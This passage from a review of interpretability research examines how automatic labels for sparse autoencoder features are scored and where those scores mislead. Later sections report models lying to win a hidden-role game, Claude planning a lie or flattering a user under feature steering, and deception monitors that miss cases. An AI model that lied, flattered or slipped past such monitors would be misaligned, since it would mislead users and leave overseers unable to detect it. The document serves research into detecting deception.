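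To see whether the language models used these clues, Chen looked at the few cases among the first 50 features in which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three scorers had 16 such cases, made up of 11 activating texts with no mark in the middle and five inactive texts with one. A scorer that relied on the position would have got all 16 wrong. The three scorers got 14, 14 and 15 right, so they evidently did not depend on it. It is less clear whether they made some use of the number of marks, because their accuracy tended to be higher for features on which the counting rule also did well.

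A fuzzing score of 0.84 stored for a "deception" label has no natural baseline, because a rule with no access to the label can score close to 1. The clue takes different forms in other software. The current version of EleutherAI's delphi no longer centres the texts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive texts, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Chen also found that ten of the 50 activating texts in delphi's test were examples the explainer had already read.

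Simulation scores can also mislead. OpenAI's published test sets for neurons list the five most strongly activating texts first. In a sample of 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the neurons' actual activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this clue. Still, the comparison shows that its simulations captured little of the variation in these test sets.

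### Swapping the labels

Giving a scorer the wrong labels tests whether it uses them. Chen built new test texts for 49 of the GPT-2 features, using 64-token windows cut so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score fell from 0.331 with the correct labels to 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, as the scorer, the average fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

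So the labels do contain information that scorers can use. But a shuffled label may come from an unrelated feature, such as one for legal terms or web addresses, and almost any label on the right subject would score higher. In the earlier example of a feature for insincere praise, the wrong label "compliments" would easily pass this test. A stricter test would swap labels only between features that fire on similar texts, such as "deception" with "secrecy" or "fiction".

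Chen also checked whether the same label scores best on different test texts. Neuronpedia has more than one label for each of these 49 features, usually two. When Chen split the test texts into halves and found the top-scoring label in each, the halves disagreed for 25% to 31% of the features. Choosing at random would produce disagreement about half the time. Small test sets can show that a label is better than an unrelated one, but they are often too small to show which of two plausible labels is better.

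The clues in the prepared texts seem to affect how high the scores are more than how the features rank. Jev's average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred texts and 0.331 on the new ones, although the two sets also differed in length and composition. The two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.73. In a planned test, Chen found no evidence that centring changed the ranking, but simulated data suggested that the test would detect only fairly large effects. Like van der Ben and colleagues, Chen did not examine abstract features separately.

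### High scores from random networks

Even a reliable score from a scorer that reads the label does not show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, so the models had learned nothing. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

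In many settings, SAEs trained normally on a language model with random weights had fuzzing scores close to those for trained models, especially the larger ones. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing in Paulo and colleagues' check, mentioned above, but there the SAE's own weights were random.

Features from a random network can score well because a given word enters the network as the same vector each time and leaves a recognisable trace in the later layers. An SAE can learn a feature that detects this trace, an explainer can correctly label the feature with that word, and a scorer can then easily predict when it activates. In a control that fits this account, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Nothing then connected one occurrence of a word with the next, and the scores were near chance.

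Heap and colleagues tested whether the features differed in kind by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Like nonlocality, this measure is an entropy, but it is computed over the tokens on which the feature fires instead of the tokens that influence it. A feature that fires only on "forever" has an entropy of zero. In random models, the entropy was generally low, which indicates features that fire on one or a few tokens. In trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

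Of the studies discussed here, Heap and colleagues' comes closest to treating abstract features separately. They plot the entropy of individual features against their fuzzing scores, but they call the analysis preliminary, and their conclusion is about average scores for whole SAEs, not whether labels for abstract features score worse. Entropy is also a rough measure of abstractness. It was consistently high in the noise control, where the features could hardly have been abstract, and a feature that responds to a long list of unrelated words would also have high entropy.

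A second study restricted the SAE instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and tested the labels on 50 activating and 50 inactive texts. In one version, where each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, the average score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

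The rule for staying "close" to the starting direction was loose. It required a cosine of at least 0.8 with that direction, which allows a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still move a feature a long way towards something meaningful. The encoder, which determines the texts on which a feature fires, was unrestricted. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values, which is the harder test for a label, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

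Several of the best-scoring features from the restricted SAEs, which were examined only briefly, had abstract labels, including "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". This label is also evaluative, but it mostly describes a set of words, like the earlier label for adjectives such as "skilled" and "qualified". A "deception" feature that responds mainly to "lie", "fraud" and "trick" could earn a high score in the same way, and results from random networks show that a model can have a feature for particular words without understanding them.

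### Does a high score predict useful steering?

Researchers often want a label so that they can change the model's behaviour, for example by lowering a "flattery" feature to make the model less flattering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better label scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, they calculated an average label score, using a form of detection, and an average steering score across 100 labelled features.

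A language model reads the steered output and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: whether it expresses the labelled concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. This prevents a feature from scoring well by making the model repeat one word endlessly.

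Across the 90 SAEs, label scores and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the better label score also has the better steering score about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where tau was 0.54, and the least sparse showed no clear correlation.

Part of the correlation may come from the labels, because both scores depend on them. The judge checks the steered text against the label, so a feature with a wrong label can lose points on both scores even if it has a strong and consistent effect on the output.

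Wang and colleagues next kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next word. This raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.13 to 0.33, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The improvement had almost no correlation with the label scores (tau = −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero). They conclude that interpretability matters little for the features that steer best, and may even be a disadvantage. But they measured the improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, which could hide a positive relation between label scores and final steering performance.

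All of these figures compare whole SAEs. The averages would look the same whether the features with the best labels in an SAE were the best or the worst for steering. The study also did not separate abstract from concrete features. A feature can have a clear effect on the output despite a low label score, as Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature does.

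## Is the label wrong, or does the feature track something else?

A low score doesn't show whether a better label would fit the feature or whether the feature responds to a mix of unrelated things. A label that names a concept can also score high when the feature tracks only the concept's usual cue, because the two occur in many of the same texts.

In this invented example, four features are all labeled "deception", and a scorer using that label correctly excludes 98% of random negatives.

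| What the feature fires on | Activating texts that match "deception" | Detection score | Would another label help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld information of any kind | 40 of 100 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Deception, recipes and football results | 40 of 100 | 0.69 | Only a list of all three |
| The words "lie", "fraud" and "trick" | 95 of 100 | 0.965 | Yes, one that names the words |
| One in five deceptive texts, with no evident rule | 95 of 100 | 0.965 | No |

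Someone using the scores would reject the withheld-information feature, which only needs a new label, and keep the one that misses four-fifths of deceptive texts. Detection doesn't reveal those misses because its activating texts all come from places where the feature fires, and its random negatives rarely contain deception.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive tool for sorting features by what went wrong, and tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three interpretability researchers each used it for about two hours. For every feature, the tool showed 20 activating examples from across the activation range, labels from three different explainers, and fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for each label. Comparing the three labels helps with the diagnosis, because labels that agree probably describe a real pattern, although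 the explainers may share a bias. Disagreement may mean there was no pattern to find.

The experts placed each feature in one of five categories.

| Category | Source of the fault | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation: the examples share no pattern | SAE | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed syntax: the labels omit a shared spelling or word form | Explainer | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
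| Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Noisy features made up 84% to 89% of the failures. If that is right, better explainers could fix at most about one failure in six, and the rest would need a better SAE.

However, the experts sorted only 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, roughly half a percent of the total. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted nearly all the others without access to the examples. For most categories, it used summary figures such as the scores, the agreement between explainers and activation statistics.

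To check the results, one author, assisted by Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this reference set by macro-F1, which averages over the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Perfect agreement scores 1. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

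The tool sends experts the ambiguous cases, and the reference set consists entirely of those, so the classifier may do better on the remaining features. This is uncertain because the reference set includes no random sample of them. The experts' hand classifications also support the finding that most failures are noisy features. Leaving aside split features, they put 16 of 21, 20 of 29 and 25 of 31 failures in that category. The figures for missed context are much weaker, because each expert found only two or three such features by hand and the classifier extrapolated from those to between 243 and 731.

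Kim and colleagues also replaced the experts with fixed cut-offs for the scores and the similarity between features. These cut-offs classified 58% of the noisy features as "well explained" and only 10% as noisy, compared with 67% to 87% recognised as noisy in the experts' sessions. The cut-off for an acceptable label was lenient, at an average score of 0.35. A stricter one would have passed fewer noisy features but also fewer sound ones.

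The noisy category may also contain abstract features that nobody recognised. A feature counts as noisy if an expert can't find a pattern in 20 excerpts, and a pattern of attitude or intention is easy to miss. For one feature, the explainers agreed on the word "missing". An expert looked for this idea in the examples, found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the feature was well explained. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, since the expert had read the labels before the examples. But someone slowly recognising a genuine concept would behave the same way. Another expert asked for a way to enter new text and see whether the feature fires, which would settle such cases.

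Some features with a clear function would probably count as noisy too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, and those best described by their effect on the output, may deserve their own categories. Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature is one that is best described by its effect on the output.

### Combining several measures

Puri and colleagues approach the same problem without experts, by comparing measures that react to different faults. In addition to clarity (whether texts written from the label activate the feature) and purity (whether its strongest activations express the labelled concept), FADE has two other measures. *Responsiveness* uses ordinary texts and measures how reliably the feature fires more strongly on those that express the concept than on those that don't. *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the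 model write about the concept:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\text{best}} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share of the model's continuations that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest share at any steering strength. If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2. The average for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B was about 0.17, so even the best steering strength usually had a modest effect.

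Puri and colleagues give examples of how combinations of these measures suggest different faults.

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The label is close but too imprecise, like "belt" for the idiom "under someone's belt" |
| Lower clarity and purity | The feature fires on the labelled word, "each", but also on many unrelated words |
| Low purity, though the label fits the main concept | The feature has several meanings and the label gives only one |
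| Low responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad |

FADE's measures are more informative than a single score, but low purity can still come from either the label or the feature, so someone has to read the examples to tell which. The measures also depend on a language model's judgement of whether a text expresses a concept. GPT-4o mini, the usual judge in this study, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but on only 45% of those in between. FADE discards the in-between texts, which for a label such as "flattery" might well include many that would show where the feature's boundary lies.

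None of the four measures reliably separates a concept from the cues that usually accompany it. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires on the words "lie", "fraud" and "trick". A model asked to write about deception will use these words, so clarity will be high. Ordinary texts about deception also contain them, which raises responsiveness and purity, and strengthening the feature may make the model write them. A test would need texts in which people deceive each other without these words, and texts that use the words but aren't about deception, to expose the mismatch.

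### Features that miss part of their own concept

A feature can fire only on text that fits its label and still miss many other texts that fit. One of DECODE's experts found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates a second feature instead. The second feature's label, "references to 'state'", was accurate, and the expert noticed the gap in the first feature only when comparing the two.

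A feature for a broad concept can stay off when a more specific feature covers the same text, which Chanin and colleagues call *feature absorption*. If one feature covers mathematics and another covers algebra, the sparsity penalty favours using only the algebra feature for a text about algebra. A "deception" feature could likewise stay off for financial fraud because a more specific feature covers it. A safety monitor that relied on the deception feature would then miss the fraud, and examples of text that activates the feature would not reveal the gap.

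When a feature fails to fire on a text written from its label, either the feature or the label could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving the label out. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activate a feature and have it write ten similar texts. *Feature sensitivity* is the share of these new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

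Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested were sensitive. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. They also inspected sensitive features with low interpretability scores and found that most made sense. Their low scores mainly reflected noise in the scoring.

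The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human annotators compared some of them with real activating examples without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

About 6% of the features with high scores failed to fire on at least half of the texts that resembled their own examples. The share could be different for abstract features, because the study excluded most features. Tian and colleagues required each feature to fire at least 15 times in two million tokens, and to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after they cut the text to ten tokens on either side. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features met both conditions. A feature that fires on a lie because of something said a page earlier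 would fail the second condition.

Larger SAEs had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven other SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces one reason features can drop out when a sentence is reworded to a common SAE design called TopK. A TopK SAE ranks the features for each input and keeps only a fixed number, such as the top 128, instead of penalising activity. A small change in wording can therefore remove the feature in 128th place by moving another feature ahead of it, even though the meaning is the same. In one case, paraphrasing a sentence moved a feature from 128th to 155th place.

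In SAEs for GPT-2, features close to the cut-off became inactive after a paraphrase in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Rare features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) tend to be close to the cut-off. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of features that can be active at once from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Changing the total number of features made little difference. Allowing more active features also improved the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, so someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would prefer the settings that made rare features less reliable.

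No label can fix a feature that disappears when the text is paraphrased. But Huang and colleagues note that the feature isn't always at fault, since some features may represent wording or syntax that the paraphrase changed. In those cases, the label is wrong if it describes the feature in terms of meaning.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the concept

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect features that respond to cues. Written reasoning often contains a stable cue, such as the word "wait", but the content of the reasoning differs from problem to problem. One feature is enough to represent the cue, whereas representing the content takes many weak features, and a sparsity penalty can set all of these to zero.

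In their simplified model, a language model's activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for the cue, and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for the varied content. It is spread randomly and evenly over $m$ further directions, all at right angles to each other and to $v_1$, and its squared length is 1 on average, so $b$ sets the strength of the content. Ma and colleagues then assume the best case for the SAE, in which it already has a feature for every one of these directions. The feature strengths $z_i$ are the ones that minimise

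$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i z_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the sparsity penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength has its own separate solution: move the original value towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and set it to zero if it was smaller than that.

The cue therefore keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$, however varied the content is. The content is spread over $m$ directions, so its typical value in any one of them is only $b/\sqrt{m}$. As $m$ grows, this falls below $\lambda/2$ and most of the values become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the content survives, measured as a share of its original squared size:

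$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\text{content}}\rVert^2}{b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

The number $u$ is the threshold $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical value in one direction. If $\lambda/b = 0.5$, the threshold is $0.25b$. The last column follows from an exact formula in the proof.

| Directions $m$ | Typical value in each | $u$ | Upper limit on the share kept | Exact share kept |
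|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.25b$ | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | $0.10b$ | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

A cue as strong as the content ($a = b$) keeps 75% of its strength in both cases, or 56% of its squared size. When the content has 100 directions, it almost vanishes. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, which can keep only a small part of the content unless they have nearly as many places as the content has directions.

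The theorem depends on the assumption that the content of reasoning has no stable part. If every piece of reasoning also shared a direction separate from any cue word, the SAE would keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem doesn't show that no such direction exists. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for their experiments and note that it doesn't describe how SAEs actually train.

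The mathematical model is not specific to reasoning. Lies probably vary in content at least as much as reasoning does, and a stable cue such as the word "lie" is more common in texts about deception than in deceptive texts. If the model also applies to deception, SAEs should find features for talk about deception more easily than features for deceiving.

### Inserting the cue into other texts

To test real features, Ma and colleagues first set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". It must keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

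The candidate reasoning features were chosen without using automatic labels. For each SAE, the language model processed 1,000 short passages of written reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, and the candidates were the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two. This was done with two collections of reasoning, one of difficult maths problems and one of general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 lists for the two collections shared only 11 to 32 features, although features for reasoning in general should have ranked highly in both. Many candidates were therefore probably responding to the subject or style of one collection.

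For each candidate, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of web text. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. If activations followed a bell curve, a small effect of 0.2 would mean that a passage with the inserted words had a higher activation than one without them about 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a large effect of 0.8.

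| Models | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with at least a small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) | 23% to 66% | 45% to 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% to 46% | 59% to 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% to 37% | 67% to 83% |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 1% to 8% | 43% to 56% |

The headline range of 45% to 90% comes from the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models and includes small effects. Large effects were much rarer in the Gemma 2 models, which most of the labelling studies used, so their features may depend less on single words.

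Chance can't explain the results, even though Ma and colleagues tried eight ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest effect. With 500 passages in each group, even an effect of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero. But a small effect may not show that the label is wrong. "Therefore" is evidence of reasoning, so a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly might also respond a little when the word appears in a recipe.

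In one SAE for Gemma 3 12B, the inserted words raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, nearly the 558 they reached on real reasoning. A few very active features dominate this average, so it overstates how close the words bring a typical candidate to its activation on real reasoning. The median candidate rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 it reached on reasoning.

The test seems to detect a real difference between features. When Lin and colleagues repeated it, features that responded to inserted words also tended to have lower nonlocality, meaning they depended on less context.

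### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on features that did not respond to inserted words. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's strongest words and examples and had it guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. A text without reasoning counted as a success if it reached at least half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5%. The search ended after three successes of each kind or ten rounds.

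None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of 117 more from Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 2 models. One feature fired strongly on examples of solving a problem in separate steps, such as multiplying 63 by 400. But it was responding to words like "separately" and "individually", and it also fired on a text about wrapping china plates separately for packing. Another feature responded to "effectively", "thoroughly" and similar adverbs in first-person accounts. It fired on a description of stocking an office break room with coffee, but not on a paraphrased arithmetic problem about a girl who gives away four of her seven stickers.

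An explainer given only the arithmetic examples would very likely have labeled the feature "step-by-step problem solving". That label might also have scored well on ordinary text, because people tend to use these words when they explain their reasoning.

But the result of zero out of 365 partly reflects how strict the test is. Three counterexamples of each kind are enough to disqualify a feature, even if it classifies 95% of ordinary texts correctly, and a capable language model that looks for mistakes will find some in almost any classifier. The test shows that these features make mistakes but doesn't measure how often.

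Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Someone who writes "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately" is planning, which many people would call a form of reasoning. The paraphrases sometimes changed more than the wording. In the original text about the stickers, a first-person narrator works out which operation to use, while the paraphrase only reports the solution. A feature that tracks deliberation rather than correct arithmetic should stop firing on the paraphrase. Gemini 3 Pro also made the final classification, so the same model wrote the counterexamples and judged what they showed.

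The results don't give an error rate for features that an explainer has labelled "reasoning", because the candidate features were chosen by contrasting collections of text. This method favours anything that distinguishes the collections, including style. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that a single feature may combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning. Wang and colleagues' test on backtracking without the usual cues gives some support to the first possibility, because the information was present in the model even though the token-level SAEs had no single feature for it.

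### Features used against jailbreaks

Even when steering with a feature changes a model's behaviour, the result can be misleading about what the feature represents. Assogba and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. They compared feature activity on plain harmful requests with activity on the same requests in disguise, and selected the features that differed most. Steering with these features made the model refuse disguised requests more often, including requests with a kind of disguise that was not used in the selection. This result does not establish that the features detect harmful intent, or that the defence restores a signal the disguise had weakened.

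Lin and colleagues reproduced the selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and examined the resulting 25 features. Of these, 21 had a nonlocality of zero because they fired almost only on the first token of the text, which has no earlier context. A plain request begins at that token, but a disguised request comes after other text, so these features are off by the time the model reaches it. Position alone is enough to explain why their activations differ between the two kinds of request.

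They then steered with the positional features and the other four separately, using 404 harmful requests. For comparison, they pushed the model's activations in random directions by the same amounts.

| What was added to the model's activations | Safe responses to disguised requests | Safe responses to plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| All 25 features | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| The 21 positional features | 91.1% | 91.5% |
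| The 4 features that respond to content | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| A random direction, as large as the push from the 21 | 63.0% | 94.3% |
| A random direction, as large as the push from all 25 | 77.5% | 96.6% |

The positional features account for the whole improvement, and the features that respond to content contribute nothing. Even a random push raised the rate of safe responses considerably, so some of the benefit does not depend on what any feature represents. Lin and colleagues leave open why a signal for the start of a text should make the model refuse.

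The defence did work against the disguise tested. But a feature that detected harmful intent should help wherever a harmful request appears, and there is no reason to expect this of a feature that marks the first token. On undisguised requests, steering with the positional features alone made the model slightly less safe.

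## What happens when features labelled deception or flattery are tested on behaviour?

Researchers can test a feature on behaviour by checking whether it is active while a model lies or flatters, or by steering with it to see whether the model lies or flatters more or less. These tests provide evidence about automatic labels only if the researchers chose the feature by its label. If they instead chose the features whose activity differed most between honest and dishonest answers, those features will usually separate the two kinds of answer, whatever their labels are.

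### Steering Claude towards praise and secrecy

Templeton and colleagues chose features in Claude 3 Sonnet by searching with prompts and using the labels as a guide to the candidates. They often kept only features that were active on every prompt in a set, such as Claude's own examples of AIs pretending to be good, and inactive on contrasting prompts.

Besides the feature for sycophantic praise, they found features for manipulation, secrecy, biding one's time and "treacherous turns", in which someone cooperates until they can safely betray the others. The texts that activate these features most strongly are about ordinary human dealings. For treacherous turns, they include descriptions of a company takeover and of an online platform that introduces advertising once it dominates its market. For secrecy, they include descriptions of covert operations but also of a pseudonymous donation to a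 synagogue, which few people would call deceptive.

Steering these features clearly changed Claude's behaviour. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that the saying was old and well known. With the sycophantic praise feature fixed at five times its highest observed activation, Claude called the user an unmatched genius and also accepted the false claim, so the feature did more than add compliments. With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude used its scratchpad to plan a lie to the user.

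These are single examples, and the features do not reach such strengths on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues say a similar experiment with a hatred feature might amount to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist. The experiments show that strongly steering with these features can make Claude flatter or lie, but they don't establish that the same features are involved when it does so without steering.

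The "forget" example comes closer to this, because Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word without any steering. Raising the feature for internal conflicts to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. A search for labels about deception would have found neither feature. Templeton and colleagues see this as an advantage of SAEs, which can find features nobody would have thought to look for. They consider the existence of deception features less important than when those features activate, because knowing about lies differs from lying.

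### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for this activity in a game adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. Five players are secretly divided into two sides, and one side wins immediately if the players elect its hidden leader president. The model enters a prewritten game in the sixth round as the hidden leader, and two players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches but add that nobody can check.

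All 38 models tested lied at least once, but the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the rates of lying varied widely. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial. The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, so DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show that models deceive spontaneously.

They then examined lies from the game with Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. They chose features by searching the labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood", so this tests the labels directly. Of the features they name, four were inactive on most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

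The four inactive features are not equally strong evidence against their labels. A feature for misinformation in the news could be labelled correctly and still not activate on a lie in a party game. The two features with general deception labels are a fairer test, and neither activated. The active secrecy feature is also hard to interpret, because the prompt is full of words about secrecy. It includes the game's title, "Secret Agenda", a mention of the players' "secret loyalties" and an explanation that all roles are hidden. A feature for such words could be active even if the model told the truth.

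DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested the features on examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and concealed insider trading. Gemma was only reading GPT-4's deception, so these examples test whether a feature responds to deception in a text and are no evidence about deception by Gemma itself.

The steering experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's dashboard, which lets users set a feature anywhere from −1, described as complete suppression, to +1. They tested more than 100 hand-picked features in a version of the game about snails and slugs. As leader of the slugs, the model kept claiming to be a snail, both when the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 and when it was set to +1.

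There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Raising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. This last case is a success for a deception label, although the label describes the victims rather than the liar.

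The failures are weaker evidence than the number of features suggests. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their trials as few and their findings as preliminary, and a small number of answers can easily hide a partial effect. If suppressing a feature cut the rate of lying from 95% to 60%, three answers would all be lies about one time in five. Suppression also does nothing to a feature that is already inactive. If Llama's deception features were as inactive during the lie as Gemma's, the failed steering would add little to the finding that deception features did not activate.

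For comparison, DeLeeuw and colleagues turned down a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", and the model stopped mentioning bananas, which shows that the dashboard worked. But bananas are a topic, so the equivalent test for a deception feature would be whether the model stops talking about deception. To stop the lie in the game, steering has to make the model say "Slug" instead of "Snail", even though "Slug" will probably lose the game.

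A separate experiment ignored the labels and compared SAE activity on 149 prompts about insider trading. The overall pattern differed between answers in which Llama made the trade and answers in which it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation". But an answer that places a trade contains more about trading than a refusal does, and placing an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SAE features detect deception any better when their labels are ignored.

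### Deception features that had an effect

Other researchers got different results with the same model and an SAE from the same company. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features related to deception and role play. In nearly all 38 categories of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model answered more truthfully when these features were suppressed than when they were amplified. The steering strengths were between 0.4 and 0.6 in each direction, well inside the range used for the snail game, so a limited range can't be the whole reason steering failed there.

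The difference between the tasks may explain more, because a wrong answer on TruthfulQA usually repeats a popular belief, whereas the player in the game conceals something the prompt has just stated. The comparison between suppression and amplification also doesn't show which of the two had the effect. Suppression could seem to help only because amplification made answers worse. Suppressing the same features made the model claim to be conscious almost every time, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of a general honesty mechanism. But one of the features is labelled as maintaining a role by concealing the model's artificial nature, so changing it could alter how the model talks about itself without making it more honest.

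*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports the strongest steering effect. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. Lim and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. Lowering ten features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept the secret. Raising them made it keep the secret in 21% of the cases where it had revealed the word.

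In the study by Lim and colleagues, "deception" means keeping a secret on instruction, which most people would call confidentiality. The two most influential features are labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", which fit this behaviour better than "deception" does. Lim and colleagues started from words such as "private" and "hidden", traced their influence through the model, and looked for features linked to concealment. They kept only features that changed an answer when used for steering, which guaranteed some success.

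The steering was also strong. To lower a feature of strength *x*, they subtracted 5*x*, which left it at −4*x*, a value it could not take without steering. Raising the features also had an unintended effect, making the model give the word away in half of the cases where it had previously kept the secret. This suggests that part of the steering's effect comes from disrupting the model's ability to follow the instruction.

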